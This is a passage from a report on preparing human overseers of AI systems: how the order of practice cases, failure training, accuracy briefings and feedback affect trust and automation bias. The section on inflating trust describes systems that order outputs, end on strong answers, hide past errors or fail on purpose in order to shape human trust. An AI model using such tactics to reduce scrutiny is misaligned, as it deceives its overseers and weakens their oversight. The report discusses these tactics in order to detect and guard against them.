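If reliance can recover within 14 cases, an error early in practice may have little influence by the end. But Kim and colleagues report a persistent drop, which is a reason not to count on this.

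The strongest evidence that late errors matter more comes from Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. They had 364 people review 14 images with an AI classifier, as military operators looking for security risks or as moderators protecting children on social media. Most people saw the classifier flag one harmless image as dangerous, while the rest saw no error. The error was severe or mild, and came first, last or at a random point. At the end, everyone rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5.

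Trust was lowest after a severe error on the last image, averaging 2.72. After a mild error in the same place, it averaged 3.35. One participant said, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

The effect was significant only in the military scenario, where a severe last error lowered trust by 0.7 to 0.9 points compared with several conditions that had a mild error or no error. Freel and colleagues did not report a significant difference between a severe first error and a severe last one, the comparison that would isolate order. Each of their 16 conditions had only about 23 people, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. When they left out everyone who saw no error, the timing of the error still mattered overall (p = 0.047), but the evidence that timing mattered more for severe errors weakened (p = 0.08).

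### Systems whose reliability changes

Robotics researchers have studied longer spells of poor performance. In Desai, Medvedev and colleagues' *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (2012), people steered a robot through a slalom course and could switch between letting it drive itself and sharing control. The robot's reliability dropped at different points in the run. These drops affected how much people trusted the robot, and when and how often they switched modes.

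In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reanalyzed that experiment to see how people responded to warnings about the robot's wrong turns. When the drop came near the start, people took longer to leave autonomous mode after a warning. This goes against the idea that people are most sensitive to early failures, though it rests on only a few dozen switches. People who received more warnings before switching trusted the robot less but let it drive more. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that these people couldn't tell the robot's failures from their own and settled for the easier way of driving.

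In a later robot experiment, *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) measured trust both during and after the run. Early drops in reliability lowered trust at the time, but questionnaires at the end did not show the loss. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) examine how the type and sequence of a robot's repeated failures affect how people see it.

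Experiments with a simple colour task show that the effects on trust can be unstable. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked 80 people to judge whether each of 300 images contained more blue or more orange. People answered, saw an automated aid's recommendation and answered again. The aid's accuracy rose in steps from 50 to 100 percent for half of them and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the rest, so its overall accuracy was 75 percent for both groups.

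Trust barely changed in either group, and the groups did not differ. But when people disagreed with the aid, the share who switched to its answer tended to rise in the group whose aid improved and fall in the group whose aid got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the task with another 80 people and told them the right answer after every image. This time, people who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, and neither group's trust followed the changes in accuracy. For the last 50 images, the group with higher trust had an aid that was no better than chance, while the other group's aid was always right. The statistical test seems to have treated repeated measurements from one person as coming from different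 people, so the result is less certain than it looks. If the result holds, people's first impressions of the aid lasted through 250 rounds of feedback.

Holland and colleagues also describe an earlier version of the task that gave no feedback. Trust fell in both groups, even though one group's aid was improving. So three similar experiments each produced a different pattern of trust.

In all three, people's final answers became more accurate when the aid did. This could happen even if their reliance didn't adapt to the aid's accuracy, because someone who followed the aid on a fixed half of the images would also score higher as it improved. How often people switched to the aid's answer is better evidence, and only the 2024 experiment recorded that.

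### Why the results conflict

An order effect requires people to notice the errors. The insect experiment shows this most directly, since the same sequence affected trained participants but not novices. The need to notice errors may also explain why the cooking-video students' estimates of the model's weaknesses didn't depend on order. Nourani and colleagues point out that students could fairly easily see when the tool had wrongly included a video, because the list of matches was usually short. To find a video it had wrongly left out, they had to look through a much longer list.

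Findings on early and late errors conflict partly because of when trust is measured. In Freel and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the error first then saw 13 correct images, which gave them time to regain trust, while those who saw it last saw none. Kahr and colleagues found that trust dips after an error at any point and then recovers. A questionnaire right after the last case will therefore measure a late dip at its lowest and may miss an early one, as happened with the robots. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* notes that most studies of trust in AI measure it only at the end. Those studies will tend to find a recency effect, in which late errors lower trust more than early ones.

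The severity of a mistake matters too, but becoming warier after a severe one isn't necessarily a bias, because checking is more useful when missed errors do more harm. A bias would show up as a difference in wariness between people who saw the same severe mistake at different times and had the same chance to recover from it.

Finally, people differ in how free they are to stop using a system. The people who stopped asking for house suggestions fit the earlier account of overseers who give up before they can see a system do well. Kim and colleagues' finding that control removes the effect of timing can also fit that account, because control over how to use a prediction is different from a choice between using a system and abandoning it. Someone who can give an algorithm less weight after an error may keep consulting it and see it recover. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through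 Generative AI*, a summary of Kim's research, also reports that people are more willing to rely on AI recommendations when they can adjust how much they depend on them.

The effects on trust and reliance differ enough that a designer can't predict one from the other. In some experiments, trust recovered slowly or not at all, while behaviour followed the system's current accuracy fairly well. Kahr and colleagues found that late errors lowered trust but did not significantly lower reliance. Early errors reduce reliance more consistently than late errors, at least when people can't easily check individual outputs.

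There is much less evidence that any order helps overseers tell right outputs from wrong ones. The cooking-video students predicted the model's output little better than chance in both orders. The house-hunters told right suggestions from wrong ones quite well, but by checking the requirements, which they could have done whichever order they saw.

### Choosing an order for practice cases

A designer has at least four options. The experiments test the two extremes much better than the alternatives.

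| Order | How far these experiments test it | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths first | Directly, in several | People are less likely to underestimate or abandon the system | They may miss the errors that follow and overestimate its accuracy |
| Errors first | Directly, in several | Fewer wrong answers in the cooking-video task | Reliance may drop and stay low, even if the system does well later |
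| Alternating | Barely | No long run of successes or failures distorts the first impression | A random-looking mix may hide the pattern in the errors |
| Matched contrasts | Not at all | Each pair shows which cases to doubt | The designer needs a pattern that people can recognise |

Showing overseers errors first is an unreliable way to make them cautious, even where caution is warranted because accepting a wrong output does far more harm than discarding a right one. Their wariness may fade within a dozen cases or last for months, and it applies to good outputs as well as bad ones. Telling overseers how much harm a missed error does, and how readily they should therefore reject outputs, would shift their threshold more predictably.

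Showing strengths first has the opposite weakness. After the cooking-video experiment, Nourani and colleagues suggested guiding people mainly towards the system's strengths at first, while showing an occasional error and putting more effort into explaining errors than successes. After the insect experiment, they proposed showing examples of both right and wrong outputs at the start, so that experts don't form an impression from an unrepresentative run of outputs. Both ideas are sensible, but neither experiment tested them.

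Researchers have tried alternation only in rough forms. Some of the house-hunters had a good session, then a bad one, then another good one, and their average trust was no different from that of others with two good sessions. Freel and colleagues placed a single error at a random position, which isn't really alternation. The earlier 20-case example is a better argument for mixing, because spreading the failures out removed most of the recency effect.

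Matched contrasts pair a case the system gets right with a similar case it gets wrong. For the tumour-cell detector, a designer might pair a slide it reads well with a similar-looking slide from a source it reads badly. This draws attention to the difference between the two cases rather than to the overall number of failures. The closest evidence comes from Mozannar and colleagues, whose teaching method used contrasting pairs and led more people to write accurate rules than an older method did. But the two methods also differed in other ways, so the contrasts may not have caused the improvement.

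Matched contrasts near the start, followed by a mix of successes and failures, therefore seem the best default. The evidence for this is indirect, and the advantage over a plain mix could be small. If the practice set includes a severe error, a few ordinary cases should follow it so that overseers don't start real work right after seeing it. Overseers also need feedback on the contrasts, because those who can't recognise the error will otherwise think both cases are successes.

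Designers should also consider what overseers saw before onboarding. An overseer who took part in a pilot of a much weaker version has already seen errors first. The colour experiments suggest that she may not raise her opinion of the system just because it has improved, so it would help to tell her what has changed and show her new results on the cases the earlier version got wrong.

### Using order to inflate trust

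Anyone who can arrange cases to make trust more accurate can also arrange them to make it too high. A vendor who wants a trial to end in a purchase has reason to save the most impressive outputs for the end, or to start with a long run of easy successes, and could do either using only genuine outputs.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* reports experiments in which a robot cleared a table with 201 people in simulation and 20 in person. The robot planned its actions using an estimate of each person's trust. It moved low-risk objects first to build trust, and sometimes failed on purpose to adjust it. The aim was to improve the team's performance, and the researchers report that this worked. With a different aim, such as minimizing human intervention, the same method could teach people to stop watching when they shouldn't.

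Freel and colleagues warn that a system trained to maximise engagement or compliance could learn such tactics without anyone intending it. For example, it could learn to end on a strong answer because that makes people forgive earlier mistakes. They list design choices that deserve scrutiny, including showing accurate outputs last, adding confident summaries at the end and hiding past errors. They present these as hypotheses, since their experiment tested single errors at different points, not deliberate manipulation.

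They also argue that regulating AI by field of use can miss this risk. A system in a low-risk category under the EU's AI Act could still present its outputs in an order that distorts trust. They propose safeguards, including tamper-proof chronological logs that let an auditor see what the system produced and when.

An organisation could tell from a log that someone had reordered the outputs, but not whether the order had misled people. To find that out, it could give different overseers the same practice cases in different orders, then test them all on the same new outputs. If one order leads overseers to accept more of the wrong outputs without helping them recognise the right ones, it has inflated trust, whatever the designer intended. The organisation should choose the cases and their order itself, or have someone who gains nothing from the sale do so.

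## Letting overseers practise on the system's failures

Telling overseers that a system makes errors is the simplest way to prepare them, but it doesn't always work. In several experiments, people who had heard a warning still followed wrong advice or missed problems the system didn't report. Practising on failure cases takes longer than the minute needed for a warning, and it can leave overseers too suspicious.

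### Warnings alone

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. They knew the aid could miss events or give wrong advice, and that the map and gauges were always right.

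The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while people without it missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid's advice contradicted the map or gauges, and people followed the advice 3.92 times on average. Overall, people still did better with the aid, giving about 89 correct responses per 100 events compared with 84 without it.

These people hadn't ignored the warning. When Skitka asked them afterwards, they estimated on average that the aid had announced 81 percent of events, although it had announced 94 percent. Noticing some of its errors may have lowered their estimates. They underestimated the aid and still followed about two-thirds of its wrong advice, so a general belief that it was fallible clearly wasn't enough for them to know when to check it. They also had to give much of their attention to the joystick, which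 a warning can't change.

In a second experiment, Skitka tried stronger instructions on 144 students. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's advice, told another that they must, and taught a third about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the three groups followed wrong advice 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 times out of six. Only teaching students about the errors made a significant difference, and it didn't reduce the number of events they missed. Showing the word "Verify" beside each recommendation had no effect, and neither did adding a second crew member.

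Instructions and practice can reduce automation bias. The most effective instructions Skitka tested cut one kind of error by a third, and practice on actual failures has sometimes worked better. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The evidence supports them if preventing bias means eliminating it.

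### Meeting a failure in training

Manzey and his colleagues ran experiments with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something breaks, an automated aid sounds an alarm, gives a diagnosis and suggests a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on instruments, each of which shows its reading for ten seconds. Because the computer records every click, the researchers could measure how much operators checked the diagnoses, separately from whether they caught the aid's errors.

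Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. They taught all the students to find faults by hand and warned them to cross-check the diagnostic aid. The students then practised with the aid on ten faults. It failed to announce two of them for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

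In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students whose training had included missed faults, 18 percent failed to notice the tenth fault in time, compared with 80 percent of those who had only heard the warning. The groups were tiny, so this means about two people out of 11 and eight out of ten. Still, the difference is large, and it fits how the students behaved beforehand. While the aid reported no problem, the first group looked at about 19 readings a minute and the second at 14.

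When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 18 percent of the first group and 22 percent of the second failed to notice it. A single earlier miss during the test had brought the second group almost level with the people who had practised. The main benefit of the practice was therefore in helping people catch the first failure, which matters a great deal if that failure could hurt someone.

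It's less clear that experiencing a failure is better than any possible warning. People who were only warned learned that failures might occur, while those who practised saw that the aid could stay silent during a fault, and that it did so about twice in ten. A warning with the same information might have worked nearly as well. Bahner and colleagues didn't test one, but Skitka's results give some reason to think a more specific warning helps.

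### Practice with one kind of failure doesn't cover another

At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. 74 percent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the two groups. Practice with missed faults had made people watch the instruments more closely when the aid was silent, but it hadn't made them check its diagnoses more carefully. Both groups looked at about 60 percent of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis.

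Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite arrangement. People who had seen an automated aid make wrong diagnoses in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning. But they did not watch the system more closely than the others when the aid reported no fault.

A later process-control experiment tested whether the effects of training lasted a week. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with an aid that was fully reliable for some, gave wrong diagnoses for others, and missed faults for the rest. A week later, they all worked for three hours and met both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also caused far more operator errors than missed faults did. The training had produced different levels of trust, but these differences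 disappeared during the test.

Bahner and colleagues see this as a useful ability to judge each function separately, which Lee and See called specificity, rather than a failure to learn the general lesson that the aid makes mistakes. The aid's diagnoses had always been right during the missed-fault training, so the students had no direct evidence against them. However, Bahner and colleagues also cite a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray in which distrust spread from one function of a system to others.

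An overseer who practises only on a coding agent's wrong code may not get better at noticing when the agent skips a requirement, so she needs to practise on both kinds of failure.

### Checking more and following less wrong advice

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested whether experiencing one wrong diagnosis makes people less likely to follow the next wrong one. They used the life-support simulation with 88 engineering students. All the students were told that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it, according to an earlier account of the experiment, *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010).

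The aid started by giving half the students a wrong diagnosis. It gave every student either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, then a wrong one. Of the students who had seen no earlier failure, 20.4 percent followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5 percent of those who had seen one.

Most of this difference came from the short sessions.

| People who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
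|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

In the longer sessions, people's trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from the early failure. Their checking stayed high throughout, at 97.4 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0 percent for people who hadn't met a failure. Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. That seems right for checking, but after 20 correct diagnoses, nearly the same number of people in each group followed the wrong advice. The experiment had too few people to show whether the early failure had stopped protecting them or chance had hidden the effect.

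A person can also check the right readings and still miss the error. Of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had looked at every reading they needed to reject it. Four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

The same thing happened in their first experiment, where 11 of the 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked everything. People who caught the error spent longer than usual on the readings that didn't fit, while those who checked but missed it went at their normal pace.

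Practice that rewards overseers for opening the right files or clicking the right instruments could teach them to perform checks without thinking about the results. It would be better to ask them what each check showed and whether it agrees with the system's output. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that organisations like to respond to apparent over-reliance on computer support in general with training or new procedures, but that these don't address all of its causes. More practice won't help much if overseers have too little time to think about what they are looking at.

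### Choosing the failures

A designer doesn't need to show people many failures to change how they check. One wrong diagnosis was enough to keep checking high for two hours, and two missed faults out of ten made a large difference to how people handled the next one. One or two failures of each important kind is a reasonable starting point, though these experiments didn't compare different numbers. More examples may help if the errors take different forms that overseers need to learn to recognise.

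The kinds of failure that overseers practise on should depend on what the system does. For a tool that summarises medical records, practice could include a false statement, a missing allergy and a correct fact attached to the wrong date. The overseer would find each of these with a different check. If there isn't time for all of them, the designer should favour errors that do serious harm and that overseers tend to miss without practice.

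An overseer who doesn't notice a failure will count it as another success. Bahner and colleagues had students record every fault and gave them feedback after each 20-minute practice block, to make sure they knew what the aid had missed. Very obvious errors teach little, because overseers already catch them, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did with code that visibly failed its checks. The most useful practice errors are probably ones that an overseer's usual check misses but a better one would find, with the answer revealed afterwards.

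Making overseers face a consequence for a mistake can help them notice and remember it. In the life-support simulation, an operator who ordered the wrong repair had to keep controlling the broken system by hand until the right repair was complete, which was unpleasant but fairly realistic. However, none of these experiments compared practice with and without such a consequence, so it may not have contributed to the results.

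A practice score should also deduct points for rejecting correct outputs, so that it doesn't reward rejecting everything. For example, if missing an error does ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct output, the score could deduct ten points for each missed error and one point for each correct output rejected.

### What error-rich practice teaches about frequency

Practice full of failures, like any set of specially chosen examples, can give overseers the wrong idea of how often the system fails. They may then misread warning signs once real work starts.

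Suppose overseers learn to look for a warning sign, such as a coding agent's report that mentions no tests. The sign appears on 50 percent of wrong outputs and 10 percent of right ones. In the practice sessions, 30 percent of outputs are wrong, compared with 3 percent in real work.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Practice | Real work |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 300 | 30 |
| Wrong outputs with the sign | 150 | 15 |
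| Right outputs with the sign | 70 | 97 |
| Chance that an output with the sign is wrong | 68% | 13% |

The same calculation works with odds, which are the chance that an output is wrong divided by the chance that it is right:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × 5

A sign that multiplies the odds of error by five raises them from 3/7 to 15/7 in practice sessions, which is a 68 percent chance of error. In real work, where errors are much rarer, the same sign raises the odds from 3/97 to 15/97, or a 13 percent chance.

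An overseer who learned to reject every output with the sign would do fairly well during practice, catching about two errors for each right output she discarded. In real work, she would discard more than six right outputs for each error she caught, so the sign is a poor reason to reject an output. It is still a good reason to check one, because only about 1.7 percent of real outputs without the sign are wrong. If a check catches 80 percent of errors and a missed error takes 300 minutes to repair, as in the earlier example, a check is worth up to 32 minutes when the sign is present and about four when it isn't.

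Evidence from newer AI systems is thin. In the 2026 diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people bid on average only about six cents less to use the tool after seeing it fail in five of ten demonstrations than after seeing it fail in one. Each success paid 50 cents, so bids should have been 20 cents lower if people expected to succeed as often as the tool did in the demonstrations. But people had to write their own prompts, so their bids also depended on how well they thought they could do that.

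Participants in this experiment decided whether to use a tool but didn't have to find errors in its work, so the experiment can't show whether seeing failures makes someone a better overseer. The 2024 exercise by He and colleagues comes closer to testing that, and it lowered reliance without making it more accurate. Neither result contradicts the process-control experiments, in which people practised on the same kinds of failure they later had to catch and could check the instruments themselves. But designers shouldn't assume that the benefits of that practice will carry over to checking a language model's long answers, which may take more skill.

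### Why overseers miss rare errors

Overseers who start out too suspicious may not stay that way. Once they begin real work and see mostly correct outputs, they may start to miss the few errors. People are more likely to miss a target that rarely appears, which visual search researchers call the low-prevalence effect.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found the effect in radiologists who were looking for breast cancer. The radiologists knew that the researchers had slipped test cases into their clinical work, but not which scans were the test cases (WBUR, 2011). They missed 30 percent of the cancers in these cases, but 12 percent when they read the same 100 cases in one sitting, with cancer in half of them. The sitting was also obviously a test, outside ordinary clinical work, which may explain part of the difference.

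People who reliably find common kinds of target can still miss rare kinds. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches for illegal items in a security-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found items in 92 percent of cases when those items appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but in only 27 percent of cases when they appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. An overseer might likewise stay alert to an AI's common mistakes but miss a rare and more dangerous one.

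When people missed rare targets in one laboratory task, it was often because they had responded too quickly rather than because they had failed to see them. They caught their mistakes when they could correct their last response. A short chance to undo an approval might therefore help some overseers.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people usually find fewer targets and make fewer false alarms. This suggests that they give up searching sooner and require more evidence before reporting a target (their criterion rises).

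Some of that rise is sensible. For an overseer with discrimination d′, the criterion with the lowest expected harm is:

c = ln[(share right ÷ share wrong) ÷ h] ÷ d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and h is the harm from missing an error divided by the harm from discarding a correct output. The table applies the formula to an overseer with a d′ of 1.8, like A and B in the earlier example.

| Outputs that are wrong | h | Best criterion | Errors caught | Right outputs discarded |
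|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 0.47 | 67% | 9% |
| 3% | 1 | 1.93 | 15% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 30 | 0.04 | 80% | 17% |

If missing an error and rejecting good work did equal harm, an overseer who learned that only 3 percent of outputs are wrong should let most of the errors through, because catching them would mean rejecting too much good work. If a missed error does 30 times as much harm, she should reject outputs far more readily. Evans and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about people in general. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that they think the way people respond to rarity is probably useful in most circumstances but may not be in medical screening. Teaching overseers the real error rate without teaching them how much harm a missed error does could therefore make them miss more of the errors that matter.

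### Teaching the real error rate separately

Besides telling overseers that the practice set contains unusually many errors, a designer can show them the real rate. After the practice, overseers can look through 1,000 unselected outputs with the 30 wrong ones marked.

A short block of realistic cases won't reliably teach overseers how often the system fails. If 3 percent of outputs are wrong, a random set of 20 has a 54 percent chance of containing no errors. Overseers who saw such a set might decide that the system never fails, while those who saw two errors would think it fails 10 percent of the time. A realistic block can still help people get used to long runs of correct work, provided they have learned the error rate from the larger record.

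The designer should then return to the warning signs and show how often outputs with each sign are wrong at the real error rate. In the example, an overseer could review all 112 outputs with the sign and find that 15 are wrong. To check her understanding, the designer can ask how many of the next 100 outputs with the sign she expects to be wrong. If she says about 70, she is still using the practice rate. If she says three, she has learned the overall rate but forgotten that the sign makes an error more likely.

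## What to tell overseers and what feedback to give

An overseer who reads a system's error rate in a briefing will soon be able to compare it with her own experience. If the two differ, she has to decide which to believe. A briefing can achieve little if she dismisses its figure after a few cases, and it can do harm if she keeps believing a figure that doesn't apply to her work.

### Stating an accuracy figure

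In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), people predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. For each of 40 dates, people made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Halfway through, a screen showed them their accuracy and the model's so far.

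In the first experiment, 1,994 people saw the same model predictions, 80 percent of which were right in the first half. Some people read that the model had been 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent accurate on earlier data, and the rest read no figure. Before the feedback screen, those who read 90 or 95 percent generally switched to the model's answer more often than the others. The stated figure explained about 6 percent of the variation in switching before the screen and 1.4 percent after it, though the later effect was still statistically significant. Paying people ten cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference.

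Two further experiments varied how well the model did in the first half. When it got everything right, people who had read that it was 90 percent accurate kept following it more than people who had read 60 percent, but this difference disappeared when it got only 55 percent right. When the stated figures were further apart, at 50 and 90 percent, some difference remained even after the poor start. Whichever figure people had read, they followed the model more in the second half if it had done better in the first.

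People may have given too much weight to the 20 cases they saw, since Yin and colleagues calculated the stated figures from 500. If those 500 cases were just like the 20, the Beta learner would start with 450 successes and 50 failures after reading that the model was 90 percent accurate. Seeing it get 16 out of 20 right would lower her estimate only to 89.6 percent. Such a small change is reasonable, because a model that really is 90 percent accurate gets 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13 percent of the time.

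A model that is 90 percent accurate would get 11 or fewer out of 20 cases right less than once in 10,000 tries, so the 500 test cases were almost certainly unlike the 20 new ones. Anyone who sees such a result should largely ignore the stated accuracy, as people in the second experiment seem to have done.

An accuracy figure is much more useful if the overseer knows which cases it came from. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool could test it on a few hundred of its own past cases and report that accuracy instead of the vendor's. If it has only the vendor's figure, it should explain how the vendor's patients differ from its own.

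Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed the model, not whether they followed it in the right cases, so the stated figure may only have shifted people's threshold for rejecting its advice.

Information about who built a system can also change how much people rely on it. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (2025), Chu, Karcz and colleagues gave 42 students a practice job interview, then showed them ratings and advice that researchers had written but presented as an AI's. Half the students read that a graduate student had built a basic model from 150 interview transcripts, and the other half read that Meta had built an advanced model trained on 63 million news articles.

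Students who read about the advanced model agreed more with its ratings, moved their own ratings closer to them and were more willing to apply the advice. Their scores on a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. It is reasonable for overseers to expect more from a large company's model when they know nothing else about it, but designers can leave out who made the model if overseers have a measured error rate.

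### Giving examples and disclosing a limitation

Many briefings include a few sample outputs or describe a known weakness. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested both with a sample of 418 people in the UK, balanced by age, sex and region. Each person judged an AI's predictions on 15 images of skin lesions. Next to each image were scores for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma and how reliable the prediction was, and a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction.

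Everyone read a general introduction to the system, then one of five briefings. The limitation in the last briefing was that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image of a lesion could change the prediction a great deal.

| Briefing | Average trust during the task (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| No examples | 0.67 |
| Two confident predictions | 0.70 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 0.71 |
| One of each | 0.71 |
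| One of each, plus the limitation | 0.73 |

Seeing confident or unconfident examples made no significant difference. These trust ratings differed significantly only between the first and last rows, with people who knew about the limitation trusting the predictions more. Perhaps openness about a weakness made the system seem more credible, or perhaps people just felt better informed. The groups did not differ on a trust questionnaire at the end, once Ventura and colleagues adjusted for how trusting people had been beforehand.

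It's hard to tell whether the extra trust was an improvement. Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings with six measures of the system's performance, such as its accuracy and the share of melanomas it caught. The limitation group and the group without examples differed significantly in how closely their ratings matched three of the six measures. The limitation also concerned altered images, so it gave people little help in deciding which of the 15 predictions to doubt.

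Each person saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and Ventura and colleagues concluded that the set mattered more than the briefing. On average, the set explained about 31 percent of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, while the briefing added about 3 percent. However, much of the 31 percent is probably built into the measure, because the system performed better on some sets than on others. Someone who rated every case 0.7 without noticing anything about the system would be off by 0.1 on a set where the system is right 60 percent of the time and by 0.2 where it is right 90 percent.

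The trust ratings give a fairer comparison. The set of cases people saw explained 6.4 percent of the variation in those ratings, and the briefing explained another 5.4 percent. So the cases affected trust, but perhaps not much more than the briefing did.

Ventura and colleagues also found no sign that people's judgments became more accurate over the 15 cases. That isn't surprising, because nobody told them which predictions were right, and most people can't diagnose melanoma by eye.

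The experiment measured only what people thought of the predictions. Participants never made a diagnosis, so they had no advice to accept or reject. Their ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were also highly correlated (0.87 to 0.93). The results therefore can't show whether any of the briefings would change over-reliance or under-reliance.

### Telling overseers to stay sceptical

A general instruction to be careful is easy to provide, and many chatbots display one. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested such an instruction at Paderborn University and online. They had 131 people sort images into two categories, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Some people sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out, and others separated real photographs from AI-generated ones. The advice's accuracy started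 at about 90 percent, fell in steps to 45 percent, and then returned to 90 percent.

Everyone read that the AI was good at the task but made some errors. One group also read that human intuition is a useful guide to these errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI's advice.

| | Sceptical instruction | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 44.2% | 46.0% |
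| Right advice accepted | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The last two rows come from applying the earlier formulas to the acceptance rates. The instruction didn't make people noticeably better at telling right advice from wrong, and it hardly changed their threshold for accepting advice.

Peters and Scharlau also calculated how much the advice improved each person's d′, a measure of how well they told the two kinds of image apart. It rose by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the neutral group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the sceptical group benefited less from correct advice, and the analysis found no clear sign that wrong advice hurt them less. Only one of the experiment's four versions showed a benefit from the instruction. Peters and Scharlau describe the overall result as no change, with a slight tendency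 towards worse performance.

The instructions differed only slightly, and people read them just once. Peters and Scharlau mention a 2024 experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance. In Skitka's flight task, by contrast, a constant "Verify" prompt had no effect, and only teaching people about specific errors helped. An overseer who is told only to "be careful" still has to work out what to look for.

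### What to put in the briefing

For *Hello AI* (2019), researchers interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions for prostate cancer. As well as reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted information about the system's known strengths and weaknesses, its "subjective point-of-view" and what its developers had designed it to optimise. They compared this to knowing a colleague's standards when asking for a second opinion.

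What a system optimises affects how far an overseer should trust each of its answers. Suppose 200 of 1,000 slides contain cancer, and developers have tuned a system to miss as few cancers as possible. It flags 196 of the 200, but also 160 of the 800 healthy slides. Its overall accuracy is 84 percent, but it is right only 55 percent of the time when it reports cancer and more than 99 percent of the time when it reports none. A pathologist who knew only the overall figure would doubt both answers equally, so it would be better to give her a separate figure for each.

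The interviews show what pathologists wanted, which might not be what improves their decisions. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence that such information changes how pathologists work, reporting that onboarding materials for a medical AI assistant affected their strategies in a trial deployment.

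A briefing should focus on facts that would change how an overseer handles a particular output. For the tumour-cell tool, it could include the average error on the laboratory's own slides, how often the tool wrongly places a slide above the 25 percent line, and how often it wrongly places one below. It could also explain that the developers trained the tool on one collection of breast-cancer images, and show the slides on which the tool performs badly. It should also explain what happens to the patient after each kind of mistake.

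The weakness should be one that overseers can recognise in the case they are reviewing. A warning that the tool is less accurate on slides from other laboratories is useful if the slide carries the laboratory's name. A warning that the tool can be sensitive to small changes in the image applies to many systems and gives an overseer nothing to check.

### Telling people the right answers

Even a precise briefing can become outdated, and overseers then have to learn from the system's work. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether people can do this without finding out the right answers. In their four experiments, people answered 30 questions on science, logic, probability and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered those again. In the first three, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a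 language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

In the first four discussions, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the person, and the researchers counted how often people adopted its answer.

| | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
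|---|---|---|---|
| **Person unsure of own answer** | | | |
| Learned the right answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Did not learn them | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| **Person sure of own answer, and right** | | | |
| Learned the right answers | 67% | not tested | 21% |
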